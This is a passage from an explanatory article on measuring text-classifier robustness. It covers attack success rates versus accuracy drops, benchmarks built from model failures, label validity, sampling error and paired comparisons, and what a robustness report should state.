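| Attack success rate | Share of correctly classified items for which a search finds a failure | How often can an opponent with this search fool the classifier? |

Suppose noise reduces one sentiment classifier's accuracy from 95% to 85% and another's from 70% to 62%. The first has the larger absolute drop (10 points against 8) but the smaller relative drop (10.5% against 11.4%). It also loses less of its margin over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing (22% against 40%). For choosing between them to classify noisy reviews, the relevant figures are 85% and 62%.

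*FLUKE* counts every change in correctness, because accuracy can stay level even when many answers go from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) count only the changes from right to wrong. They replaced names in arithmetic problems, or wrote "$5" as "5 dollars", and between 28.8% and 45.1% of the 677 problems went from right to wrong for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy may have fallen by less, because the count leaves out any problems that went from wrong to right.

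The attack success rate can differ greatly from the drop in average accuracy, even on the same noise. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested RoBERTa on at least 100 misspelled versions of each of 1,000 SST2 reviews. With edits amounting to 10% of the characters, average accuracy was 84.5%, down from 95.3% on clean text, but RoBERTa classified every version correctly for only 13.5% of the reviews. If errors were independent across versions, the chance of classifying 100 versions of a review correctly would be about one in 20 million ($0.845^{100}$), so RoBERTa's errors must be concentrated on certain reviews.

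Worst-case scores are also much more sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose each misspelled version independently has a 1% chance of changing the review's correct label. A perfect classifier would have an average score of about 99%. But with 100 versions per review, about 63% of reviews would have at least one version with a changed label, so the classifier's worst-case score would be about 37%.

Chen and colleagues had three people check 50 successful examples for each kind and strength of noise. With typing errors, 94% were valid when 10% of the characters had changed and 26% when 30% had. They conclude that scores at high strengths understate robustness and give mild noise more weight in their overall score. The weighting helps with typing errors but not much with synonyms, where only 44% of the successful examples were valid even when 5% of the words had changed.

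An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the search makes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a defence for a document-retrieval model against a small search and a larger one. The defence seemed to help much more against the small search, a result the paper describes as a false sense of robustness. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

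### Items that other models got wrong

ImageNet-C applies every corruption to every validation photograph, regardless of how classifiers respond, so its scores are averages over a known set of conditions. A benchmark such as AdvGLUE, which kept only texts that had fooled several models, doesn't provide such an average. A score of 60% on it doesn't mean that a classifier would get 40% of all texts with the same kinds of noise wrong.

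A new model's score on selected items depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the models used to select them. For example, a benchmark might keep only the 10% of items that one model gets wrong. Another model that is also 90% accurate on the full set would score zero if it makes the same mistakes and 100% if all its mistakes are on other items.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 models and four datasets of unaltered text. They used one model at a time to select harder test items, by training many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removing the items that most of these classifiers got right. On MNLI, where guessing gets about a third right, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the items selected using the strongest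 model.

The ranking of the models varied with which model selected the items, and models built from the same base as the selecting model did much worse than others. The selection also favoured items on which annotators had disagreed, so the ranking is based on the items where the right answer is most debatable. Phang and colleagues note, however, that disagreement doesn't make a label wrong.

Items selected because classifiers missed them can still be useful if somebody checks their labels. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers had missed and tested 36 other classifiers on them. Those classifiers scored 22% on average, and 44% on the 444 images where both human relabellings found only the labelled class. These 444 images were still hard, and they make a good test of difficult cases, though not an estimate of ordinary performance.

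### Equal drops in text and images

Several things besides fragility affect how far accuracy falls, so a 20-point drop on a set of misspelled reviews and a 20-point drop on a set of blurred photographs don't show that the text and image classifiers are equally fragile.

The performance drops caused by text noise and image blur are hard to compare, most obviously because no common unit relates eight damaged words to blur at severity 3. The tester could have made either drop larger or smaller by choosing a different noise level.

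The number of classes also affects how to interpret a drop in accuracy. A two-class sentiment classifier that falls from 90% to 70% has lost half its margin over guessing. An ImageNet classifier with the same scores has lost only about 22% of that margin, because guessing among 1,000 categories is rarely correct.

Changed labels can account for some of the drop in accuracy on altered text. If a binary classifier is right 90% of the time on all texts, altered or not, and 10% of the altered texts have a new correct label, its accuracy on the altered texts measured against the original labels is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$. It appears to lose 8 points, though it is no worse at the task. Mildly blurring images would cause almost no such loss.

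A fairer comparison would adjust the text and image noise until each reduced people's accuracy by the same amount, then measure how much more accuracy the classifiers lost. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues provide the human data for images. Even then, the result would hold only for the chosen tasks and kinds of noise, since different kinds are hard for people and for classifiers.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

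A test set is a sample of the items the tester might have used, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If a classifier fails on 10 of 100 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/100}=3$ percentage points, so the interval is about 6 points either way, from 4% to 16%. (A formula better suited to small samples gives 5.5% to 17.4%.) Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

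*FLUKE* has about 100 items for each kind of edit in each task, so small differences between its scores may well be due to chance. Human checks have the same problem. Herel and colleagues estimated TextFooler's 7.2% success rate on Yelp from 100 judged texts, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

The formula assumes independent items, but five noisy versions of one review are not independent. If a classifier always gives the same answer to all five, 500 altered texts made from 100 reviews provide only as much information as 100 independent texts. Miller gives a formula that allows for related items. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. Another option is to estimate the error by repeatedly resampling questions, keeping all versions of each question together, as *A Calibrated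 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases.

To compare two classifiers, testers should give both the same items and look at the items on which they differ. Suppose that one fails on 10 of 100 altered reviews and the other on 18. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 8 points with a margin of 9.6 either way, which could easily be chance. Now suppose that nine of the failures are shared, so that one review defeats only the better classifier and nine defeat only the worse one. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

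$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n}-\left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{n}\right)^2}.$$

With $n_1=1$ and $n_2=9$, the standard error is about 3.1 points. The margin shrinks to 6 points, and the interval of 2 to 14 points no longer includes zero. Pairing helps because reviews that both classifiers get wrong provide no information about which is better. The same method works for one classifier's drop between original and altered texts.

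Language models whose answers are partly random add another source of chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. With separate samples, the difference between two models that score about 50% must be 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

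Comparing many models or many kinds of noise produces false positives. If 17 kinds of edit have no real effect and the tests are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends combining paired analysis with a correction for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied such a correction to a published ranking of nine language models, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

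More items reduce sampling error but do not correct wrong labels. With a validity rate of 80%, the responsive classifier's measured accuracy would converge to 78% as items were added, even though its true accuracy is 94%.

### What to report

A robustness report for text should state at least the following:

- **The validity rate**, with the number of items checked and who checked them. If a search chose the items, the tester should give separate rates for the candidates and for the apparent failures. A rate of 80% estimated from 100 items has a margin of about 8 points, so a perfect classifier's expected score could be anywhere from 72% to 88%.
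- **Human accuracy on the altered items**, measured against the corrected labels, beside human accuracy on the originals. If people also lose 10 points, a classifier's loss of 10 points is less worrying.
- **Separate scores for kept and changed labels.** The rigid classifier's 97% and 10% reveal a fault that its 95.6% conceals. The number of items in each group belongs here too, because the group with changed labels is often small.
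- **How the items were selected.** This includes the kinds and strengths of noise, any models that had to fail, the number of attempts the search made per item, and how many items each filter removed. For benchmarks built from failures, Guo also recommends running the same selection on a collection with known label errors and reporting how many survive.
- **The uncertainty of each score**, calculated from original texts rather than from their altered versions, and from paired differences wherever the report compares classifiers.
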